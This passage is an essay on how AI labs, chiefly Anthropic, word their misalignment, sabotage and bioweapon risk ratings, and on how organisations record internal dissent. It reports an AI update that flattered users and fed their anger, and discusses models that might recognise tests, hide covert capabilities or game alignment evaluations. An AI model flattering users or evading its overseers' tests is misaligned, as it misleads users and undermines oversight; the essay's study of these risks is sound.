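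Elsewhere in the April update, Anthropic was much too definite. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, quotes its conclusion that Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". The argument for this was that the assessment would likely have detected a coherently misaligned model. "Likely" detection can't support a flat denial. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% chance that the model is misaligned, and the tests would catch a misaligned model 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that it is misaligned is

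(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

The clean result removes about three-quarters of the risk. The sentence that Redwood quotes removes all of it.

In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic said it thought its claims still pointed to "very low", but "in an abundance of caution" it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain.

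"Caution" may be the wrong word for raising a risk rating because of uncertainty. Ben, the invented assessor, was 90% sure that a risk was 0.1%, but his doubt about the monitoring raised his overall estimate to 1%. Greater doubt about a tiny estimate usually raises it, so the higher rating may be correct, with no extra margin of safety. A lab that calls the increase caution encourages readers to believe the old rating.

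Anthropic also corrected an old rating. The February assessors had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms where the filters were off. In August, Anthropic decided that "low" would have been right for February too. Publishing the correction was good practice, and few readers would have noticed the error if the company had just printed a new rating. The correction is also evidence about how reliable the ratings are. If each of the four February ratings had only a 1% chance of resting on a flawed argument, the chance that at least one did would have been about 4%. Four ratings are too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but one correction among them suggests the rate is higher than 1%.

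### Whether "low" has a definition

Thezvi, who read all 186 pages of the August report, thinks no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and calls the result "kind of vibey". He would lean towards "medium" for misalignment, but without a definition nobody can show that his rating or Anthropic's is wrong.

The nearest thing to a definition comes from the 2025 pilot. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible in the sense that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophes. "Significant" is vague too. It rules out some readings, since a 20% chance would surely be significant, but the risk could still be 1% or one in a million.

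Anthropic has also used "low" in two senses, sometimes for the level above "very low" and sometimes for both levels together. Three of the February ratings were some form of "very low", but Anthropic's summary directly below them was that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". In the section on automated research, the assessors called the risk "low" on one page and "very low" two pages later. When the company released Claude Fable 5, it wrote that alignment risk remained low, although its April update had rated that risk "very low".

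This makes the August change easy to miss. A reader who remembered February's summary would have seen "low" in both reports and concluded that nothing had changed. A lab could avoid this by using its rating words only for ratings, much as a weather service might reserve "storm" for winds above a certain speed.

### The August formula for misalignment risk

The August report has a more explicit structure than the February one. Its subject is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models, after safeguards. In symbols (which are a simplification), the total is

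*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(other pathways) + *R*(engineered).

The first term is accidental misalignment that does harm through one of the eight pathways. The second is harm by any other route. The third is misalignment introduced deliberately, for example by tampering with training data.

Thezvi quotes how Anthropic then splits the first term. Covered risk comes from three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think is present.
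- Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, which would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations.
- Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

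Separating the factors lets someone who disagrees say which one is wrong, because the argument for low risk differs for each kind of misalignment. Known misalignment has a probability close to 1, since Anthropic has already observed it, so the argument has to rest on the harm being small and on safeguards catching most of it. Pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, so the argument rests mostly on it being unlikely.

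Thezvi accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, true by definition and of doubtful use if nobody can measure the factors. That seems a little harsh. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model also multiplies factors together, and critics could dispute it because each factor had a figure. Anthropic's version describes its factors only in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers can follow the logic but can't calculate the result.

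The words also cause problems when the terms are added. Anthropic rated deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. As Thezvi points out, the overall rating must then be at least "low", whatever the other terms are. Anthropic's statement that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall is therefore hard to reconcile with that rating, unless "low" again covered both steps.

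Several low risks can also add up to a risk that isn't low. If "low" meant anything up to 1%, five such risks could total 5%. Some of the claims are about expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, and whether that is "low" depends on what it is compared with.

### Reading the claims as percentages

Anthropic stated most of the August claims in estimative language. The table compares them with the probability bands in Directive 203, the American intelligence standard. Anthropic didn't adopt that standard, so the comparison shows only what a trained reader might reasonably infer, which may differ from what the assessors meant.

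| August claim | Anthropic's term | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" | 20–45% |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | "Very unlikely" | 5–20% |
| Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is mitigated | "Likely" | 55–80% |
| Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is mitigated | "Somewhat likely" | No such term |

Take pervasive misalignment. If "somewhat likely" means about the same as "likely", safeguards would leave between 20% and 45% of the harm unmitigated. The first and third factors together then run from

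0.05 × 0.20 = 1% to 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%.

The middle factor, the harm if misalignment occurs, has no verbal rating to convert. If pervasive misalignment with no safeguards would lead to catastrophe between 1% and 50% of the time (an invented range), the risk is between 0.01% and 4.5%, over an unspecified period. The top of that range is 450 times the bottom, and few people would call it "very low".

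Anthropic supported its "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models made pervasive misalignment "unlikely", experiments with deliberately bad training made it "somewhat unlikely", the actual training process made it "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment made it "unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Imagine an assessor who starts at 50%, and for whom each argument taken alone would lower that to 30% (for "unlikely") or 40% (for "somewhat unlikely"). If the arguments are independent, she can multiply the odds:

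(0.3/0.7)² × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.082,

which is a probability of about 7.5%, within the band for "very unlikely".

The arguments aren't independent, though. Most of them assume that a badly misaligned model would have given itself away, which depends on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities. Thezvi notes that Anthropic itself acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose there is a 30% chance that models do have such capabilities, and that all four arguments are then worthless. The estimate becomes

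0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7.5% ≈ 20%,

at the very top of the "very unlikely" band. Starting from 50% is deliberately pessimistic, and a lower starting point would give a lower answer. But the pattern would be the same, because most of the remaining doubt comes from the single claim underneath the others.

### The threat with numbers

The August report gives probabilities for one threat, a well-resourced group making a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. Thezvi gives the figures and quotes Anthropic's view that this would take several steps, and that "each step is plausible but unlikely".

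| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given group makes a serious attempt | 1–10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5–20% |

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Those totals match the table if there are ten such groups.

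Here Anthropic's assessors called a step "unlikely" when they put its probability at 1–10%, or 5–20% for the last step. Under Directive 203, "unlikely" starts at 20%. If the assessors used the word in the same way for misalignment, "very unlikely" may mean less than 1%, and the product of 1–9% calculated above would fall below half a percent. The same sentence would therefore lead a reader using the directive's table to an estimate at least several times higher than that of a reader using Anthropic's biology section.

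The figures also give some idea of what "low" can cover. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, and 1 in 20,000 is about 0.0005%. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. If a new weapon did ten times that, the average yearly loss would be about $320 billion at the higher probability and $800 million at the lower. Anthropic summed up biological risk as low but not negligible, a phrase that would have to cover that whole range.

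Thezvi thinks even the high figures are too low. Large states have built biological weapons before, so he would put the chance of an attempt well above 10% for any state that expected to succeed. He also thinks the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and he finds 5–20% per decade implausible for a step that includes accidental release. Whether or not he is right, he could make these objections only because Anthropic had published the steps. His complaints about the misalignment section are much less specific, and he often says only that he finds an argument unconvincing.

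For automated research, Anthropic quantified the event but not its likelihood. The outcome it fears most is progress equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective resources within a year. Its formal threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, is only an early warning. METR later found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Thezvi also reports a test of how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. The best model scored 62.8%, and the assessors thought a model that could fully replace research staff would score about 85%. The assessors rated the overall risk "low" with less confidence than before, and repeated that they had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

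### "We cannot rule out" and "we treat the model as"

Labs often make decisions without first settling whether a model has a given capability, and they use two standard phrases when they do. The first, "We cannot rule out that the model has this capability," is a statement about evidence. Literally, it means only that the probability isn't zero, which is true of almost anything. In practice, labs use it when their tests no longer show with enough certainty that the capability is absent, but they seldom specify how much certainty is enough.

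In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is about 2.5 times the control score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. But if we treat the control score as exact, the margin of error puts the ratio between 2.0 and 3.0, so the true ratio could have been on either side of the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, the range was about 1.2 to 2.1, entirely below the threshold.

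Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, but could still rule it out for Sonnet 4. The decision fits the numbers well, and Anthropic also had other evidence, including long conversations between biosecurity specialists and the models. But readers can't tell from "no longer comfortable" whether the assessors thought the dangerous capability was 10% or 60% likely.

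When a lab writes "we treat the model as having this capability", it commits to the safeguards that its policy requires at that level, without saying whether it believes the model has the capability. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry when it released the system in July 2025, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic treated Fable 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

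This can be a sensible way to act under uncertainty. Suppose safeguards do 1 unit of harm through lost sales and annoyed customers, and leaving them off a dangerous model would do 50 units on average. A lab should then apply them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/50, or 2%. It doesn't have to settle whether the chance is 5% or 95%, because it should apply the safeguards either way.

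If the lab uses the same phrase for three models in a row while its private estimate rises from 5% to 40% to 95%, outsiders see no change. They may still see the safeguards as a precaution when the lab is nearly certain the danger is real. The lab can also have trouble justifying relaxing the safeguards later, since it never said how likely it thought the danger was. Adding an estimate such as "we think it is about 40% likely that the model has this capability" would fix both problems without affecting the decision to apply safeguards.

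Labs don't apply this precautionary logic everywhere. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's tests of research ability. The assessors had decided that only a score below 0.6 would let them rule out that a model was as capable as an entry-level researcher, so the test could no longer rule this out. A similar result on biological weapons had led to stronger safeguards. This time the assessors looked at other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff, and concluded that the model did not yet perform at that level. They conceded that this was harder to rule out than for earlier models.

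None of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model had a better than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. That is reassuring if most of them thought the chance was around 2%, but much less so if they thought it was 45%, and the published result would be the same in both cases. Using several kinds of evidence is reasonable, since a single test can be a poor measure. But a lab that turns to staff opinion whenever a test stops giving the result it hoped for could go on ruling out a capability for a long time. Labs should decide in advance what would count as failing to rule out a capability.

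### Why labs prefer words

The reasons Anthropic gives for avoiding numbers mostly concern what it doesn't know. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research are "difficult to assess", called the threat from novel weapons "inherently uncertain", and reported low confidence in its own estimate that AI progress had been steady over the previous year. An assessor this uncertain may feel that any figure would be made up.

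In February the assessors called novel weapons inherently uncertain, but in their August biology figures they still gave a range for each step. The final range spanned a factor of 400, which honestly reflected how little they knew. If they could give a range for a weapon that nobody has built, they could probably give one for the share of sabotage attempts that their own monitoring would catch, where they can run experiments.

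Lack of consensus is a better reason not to publish a single figure, but a lab can still list the separate estimates, as with the five experts on the blackout. Readers would learn more from the list than from "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

Numbers would also make changes between reports easier to notice. If Anthropic had written 0.1% in February and 0.6% in August, newspapers would have reported a sixfold increase in the risk of catastrophe. The actual change in wording, from "very low" to "low", led to milder headlines, though the underlying change may have been just as large.

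A lab that isn't ready to publish probabilities could start by collecting them. Anthropic already asks its staff about a 50% threshold. If it asked the same 16 people for their actual probability before each release, it would know within a year whether their estimates were rising, well before any of them reached 50%.

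## Recording disagreement inside the organisation

A staff poll can show how far apart estimates are, but not who disagreed or why. To record this, an organisation has to give its experts a place to write down their disagreements and reasons, and decide who must respond to them. It can do this in at least six ways.

| Method | Who may use it | Who must reply | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the text | The drafters, on a colleague's behalf | Nobody | Everyone who gets that version of the report |
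| Signed minority opinion | A member of the group that issues the report | Usually nobody | Everyone who gets the report |
| Formal non-concurrence | Staff who worked on the document or have to approve it | The manager responsible for the document, before it is final | The official who signs it, and sometimes the public |
| Published reviewer's memo | The specialist who reviewed the evidence | An official who overrules the reviewer | The public, after the decision |
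| Anonymous poll | Whoever the organisers invite | Nobody | Whoever the organisers choose |
| Protected report to the board | Any employee | The board or its investigator | The board and a few executives |

A note of dissent in the text is the easiest to add, but the drafters decide how to word it and where to put it, as they did with the dissents in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq. An anonymous poll protects people who would not sign their names to a dissent, though in a team of six a colleague may guess who gave a high risk estimate. Formal objections require more of an organisation, and several US government agencies have long experience with them.

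### Objecting before and after a decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has had separate procedures for objecting to a draft and to a settled position. Its management directives of the mid-2010s set out the procedure for drafts, called non-concurrence, roughly as follows:

1. An employee who helped prepare a document, or who has to approve it, writes down why they disagree with it.
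2. Their supervisor comments, and the manager responsible for the document answers in writing and describes any changes.
3. The official who signs the document reads the objection and the answer first.
4. The form goes into the agency's records, and the employee can ask for its publication.

The official can still sign, but can't claim later not to have known about the objection.

An employee who thinks a settled position is wrong can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel of people who had no part in the original decision then examines the opinion, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision. The employee can appeal that decision to the top of the agency.

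Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the commission's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, and he argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He thought the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. The panel disagreed, the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running. The commission then released the case file, so outside seismologists could compare his argument with the panel's.

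Well-known dissents like Peck's make such procedures seem to work slightly less often than they do. Outsiders mostly hear about the dissents that failed, because when an objector persuades the manager at the drafting stage, the manager changes the document and there is no dispute left to report. An agency could correct for this by publishing how many objections led to changes.

### NASA after two lost shuttles

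On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them during a private break in a conference call with NASA. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original written recommendation or their continuing opposition.

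Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, published his own view as a signed appendix to its report. He had found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

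The second was Columbia, in 2003. A piece of foam hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried repeatedly to get images of the damage, but managers didn't pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return, again killing seven people.

NASA's later rules give a team member three options: agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and can go as high as the head of the agency. NASA also gave senior engineers and safety staff a reporting line and funding separate from the projects they check, so a project manager can't cut the budget of someone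 who objects.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again, and they recorded their objection on the launch paperwork. The head of the agency, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely.

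One safe flight can't show who was right, since even with a 1 in 20 chance of being lost, the shuttle would usually have returned safely. The record was unusually clear about what the dissent covered. Scolese and O'Connor thought the risk to the vehicle was too high but accepted the risk to the crew. If NASA had recorded only "two objections", a reader would probably have assumed they feared for the astronauts.

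### Published reviews at the FDA

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it normally publishes its specialists' reviews, including those that argued against approval. In 2016 these reviews revealed a long dispute over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The main trial had only 12 patients. The review team thought the evidence was too weak, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it.

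Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review side, appealed through the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes. He warned that the agency might be approving a "scientifically elegant placebo". A board examined the dispute, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, then deferred to Woodcock. With the approval, the FDA published the memos showing what Unger disputed, why Woodcock disagreed and why Califf let her decision stand.

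The dissent didn't stop the approval, but people outside the agency still had to make their own decisions. Anthem, a large American insurer, initially refused to pay for eteplirsen because it wasn't convinced the drug worked. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease over the objections of its own statisticians, and again published their review. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. The published reviews weren't the only reason for these decisions, since the agency's outside advisers had also objected in public. A hospital or a government could similarly use a lab's internal objections when deciding whether to use a frontier model.

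Unger and the statisticians were civil servants, and their agency didn't sell the drugs they criticised. A specialist at an AI lab who writes an equally blunt memo may reduce the value of her own shares in the company.

### What experiments show about dissent

An organisation can also appoint someone to disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Small groups discussed a problem while one member argued for a minority position. In some groups, that member appeared to believe it. In others, everyone knew that the researchers had asked the member to play devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion.

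People who heard the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than people in any devil's advocate group. This was true even when the advocate was known to agree with the assigned position. In a companion study, *Improving decision making by means of dissent* (2001), people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their initial view, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side.

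*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) supports part of this result. The researchers gave groups of employees and managers a business decision, then let them choose more articles to read about it. Groups that already agreed mostly chose articles supporting their preference. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias considerably, and a devil's advocate reduced it less.

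Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, three-person groups chose between job candidates. Each member had different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better than groups that began in agreement, even if nobody had favoured the best candidate at first. The groups that began in disagreement discussed the information for longer and shared more of it.

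Appointed critics are still better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which helps explain why organisations don't use critics more often.

Other research has examined whether people voice disagreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they did so only about a quarter as often. In *An exploratory study of employee silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses.

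Most of these groups were temporary and had nothing at stake, so the experiments are only moderate evidence about a lab's risk assessors, who know the subject and each other. Still, they suggest that a lab could easily improve its process by asking each assessor for a private estimate before any discussion, then inviting the person with the highest estimate to write the critical memo. That person already believes the objection, and a colleague with a similar estimate can join in.

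### Anthropic's stress-testing reviews

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is a group of internal critics. Bowman and colleagues published the team's review of their 2025 pilot under the names of Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. According to Anthropic (2025), the team could read everything the company had cut from the public version, and the drafters asked it whether the cuts were appropriate.

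In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, Bowman said that the team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Its members accepted the conclusion but disagreed with some of the report's framings. Those disagreements still matter, because a conclusion that two groups accept for different reasons may no longer hold if the models change. For example, the two groups could have agreed that the risk was "very low" while disagreeing about which safeguard kept it low.

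Bowman and colleagues also replied to their critics, though only in general terms. They largely agreed with both the internal review and METR's, noted some possible improvements in an appendix, and said they didn't endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. A point-by-point reply, like the one the nuclear regulator's managers must write, would have shown which concerns they rejected and why.

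The exercise led the drafters to substantially revise their account of how harm might occur, and the review process supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The drafters sent out their main draft on 20 August 2025 and finished on 26 October, which left time for several rounds of revision.

The internal reviews continued into 2026. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the stress-testing team's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Under the current scaling policy, colleagues' criticisms of a risk report go to the executives and the board, but Anthropic doesn't require the drafters to answer each criticism and hasn't committed to publishing any.

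Decisions to use a new model inside the company can leave even less of a record. Thezvi reports that the review before internal deployment is much shorter and mostly consists of discussions among key stakeholders. Much of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, and began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. An objection made aloud in a short meeting is easy to lose, and several of Anthropic's sabotage scenarios would begin during internal use. A one-page form listing who objected and why would take a few minutes to fill in.

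### Reporting a breach and disputing a judgment

Anthropic also has a protected channel for staff who think the company has broken its scaling policy. Anonymous reports originally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff can now choose among recipients, including an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the report is about the officer, at least one of the recipients must be a board member.

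Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly and protecting the people who make them. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic may then tell the public about the breach but doesn't have to. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an expanded version of the procedure, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they decide to report it.

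AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that Anthropic's procedure isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. The procedure does appear to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, who may notice things that employees don't.

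The channel for reporting breaches doesn't suit most disagreements that affect a risk rating. Suppose a researcher thinks a risk rated "low" should have been rated "medium". The assessors followed the procedure, and the policy doesn't define either word, so she has no breach to report. She can comment on the draft, and her comments should reach the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But she has no right to a written answer or to have her disagreement mentioned in the report.

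Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees so that they can object if redactions have left the public unable to judge the conclusion. These are final reports, so most of the 200 read them after the executives have approved the rating. An objection obliges Anthropic to get a full outside review only if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust agrees with it, and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Staff who disagree with the rating itself can still argue for a change in the next report, three to six months later.

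The rule makes it harder for the company to mislead the public deliberately, since 200 people could notice. The rule would be more useful for recording dissent if the company circulated the draft, asked every reader for a probability, and published the range of answers.

### Claude's review of the risk report

Anthropic's August report includes a review by an AI model on page 72, directly after the overall assessment of misalignment risk, where a reader is likely to notice it. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. The company then asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

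Claude began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a more abstract account.

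Thezvi says the review also raised a concern that a company may end up training models to do well on its alignment tests if it knows what they measure.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It published the report without changing the text that Claude had criticised, so the reader gets only an objection and a reply. If the drafters had scheduled the review a week earlier, they could have corrected the text.

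Claude also wrote in its review that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides. That could describe an even split or one executive holding out against the rest, and it doesn't show which arguments persuaded whom. It is odd for the public to learn of this dispute from a model's review when the staff involved could each have written two paragraphs on their views.

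A model has some advantages as an internal critic. It can search far more documents than a person could in the same time, and it has no salary or shares to lose. People can check its specific criticisms, for example by looking up whether the data mechanism did fail. Its praise is worth much less. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned and would want to make the report look good. Suppose also that an honest model would call the report candid 80% of the time, and a misaligned one always would. After a favourable review, the chance of misalignment is

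0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6%,

slightly higher than before. The favourable verdict is no evidence that the model can be trusted, though the criticisms can still be useful.

Claude was also an appointed critic, so readers might discount its arguments, given Nemeth's results. Nobody has tested whether people treat criticism from a model like criticism from a devil's advocate or like criticism from a colleague. A lab that could accept the security risk could reduce the problem of shared blind spots by giving another company's model the same access.

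### Safety groups at OpenAI and Google

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the final decision. Leaders may also decide without the group, so it can't "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release. The framework doesn't require the group to publish its recommendation or record a split vote, so outsiders can't tell a unanimous recommendation from a narrow one.

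Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, which deals with risks from very powerful future systems. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* has internal governance bodies like these review the case for releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The framework describes who reviews the evidence but doesn't give a member who disagrees a way to tell the public.

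Outsiders learn about disagreements over particular releases mostly from journalists. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, New York Times, 2023) reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation and made the risks sound less severe. Gennai told the newspaper that the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Whoever was right, the reviewers didn't control the final text of their review. If they had signed their version and Gennai had attached a reply, the executives could have read both.

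In 2024, OpenAI safety staff complained to the Washington Post that the company had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. They were disputing the quality of the evidence more than the level of risk.

OpenAI itself described another case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the model had scored well on tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company called the release decision wrong and promised to give such objections more weight. A formal procedure might have helped, but only if it accepted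 objections from people who couldn't yet quantify their concern.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories asked labs to let staff raise risk concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Whistleblower laws give some protection to staff who report to the authorities, but most disagreements about a risk rating don't involve anything illegal.

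### Leaks, lawsuits and bargaining over signatures

A lab may fear that written dissent will leak. This happened to Peck, whose opinion reached the Associated Press before the commission had released the file. Readers learned that an inspector wanted the plant to close without seeing the panel's answer beside his argument. An organisation can avoid this by publishing the objection and the reply together. Even a redacted version can record which claim someone disputed and by how much:

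> Two of our nine assessors thought this risk should be rated "medium". They think the model may recognise our tests, so they put the chance of serious sabotage within a year at 2–5%, while the others put it at 0.1–0.5%. The head of the alignment team replies in Appendix B.

Anthropic already accepts some risk of leaks by circulating its unredacted reports. If each of 200 readers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking one in a given year, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). Adding a dissenting memo to a document that so many people already have wouldn't change that chance much, though it might make the document more tempting to leak.

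Lawsuits are a more serious worry, because a memo warning of a disaster would be strong evidence for a plaintiff afterwards. But American courts can usually make a company hand over internal documents whether or not it has published them, so secrecy offers limited protection. The greater danger is that lawyers will advise staff not to write down their doubts, or will run the review themselves so that legal privilege covers it. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the use of dissent records in court. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, so that investigators can state a cause without deciding who pays. A similar rule for labs would need an exception for cases in which executives ignored a warning, because it would otherwise protect the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

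People may also soften a memo they know the public will read. Unger's language suggests that not everyone does, but his job was fairly secure. Friendly editing can also soften criticism, and the reviewers and drafters of Anthropic's pilot worked through several rounds of revision together. A lab can deal with this by keeping a dated copy of each reviewer's first draft and giving it to the board or someone outside the lab. METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the pilot's internal review, so it could have noticed if a serious criticism had disappeared from the published version.

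The hardest problem is that members of a group may bargain over the text to reach unanimity. Feynman describes an example in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). He threatened to take his name off the Challenger report unless the commission printed his appendix unaltered and dropped a late recommendation to continue supporting NASA. The commission printed the appendix and softened the recommendation into a "concluding thought".

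Such a bargain can improve a report if the dissenter is right. But readers of a unanimous report can't tell whether everyone agreed from the start or someone gave way, and this affects how much unanimity is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw, and that two assessors will notice if it does. If each keeps quiet 70% of the time, the report will be unanimous in 49% of the flawed cases (0.7 × 0.7). If nobody objects to a sound argument, the chance that a unanimous report is flawed is

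(0.1 × 0.49) / (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

If three people have doubts and each independently keeps quiet only 10% of the time, the chance that none of them objects falls to about 0.1%. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence only in an organisation where people find it easy to object.

Collecting estimates privately is the best protection against this bargaining. If a lab uses the Delphi method and publishes both rounds of estimates without names, the group can still negotiate over the wording, but readers will see the original spread and whether discussion narrowed it. A group whose range moved from 0.1–10% to 0.3–0.5% in one afternoon should have to explain what new evidence it heard.

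Labs that release models every few weeks may want a quick procedure. A differing professional opinion can take the nuclear regulator many months, but a non-concurrence can be quick because the manager only has to answer it and the official can sign despite the objection. A lab could give the manager five working days to reply. It could also require each objector to name the claim they dispute and say how the rating would change if they were right, which would discourage trivial objections and help the board decide which ones to read first.

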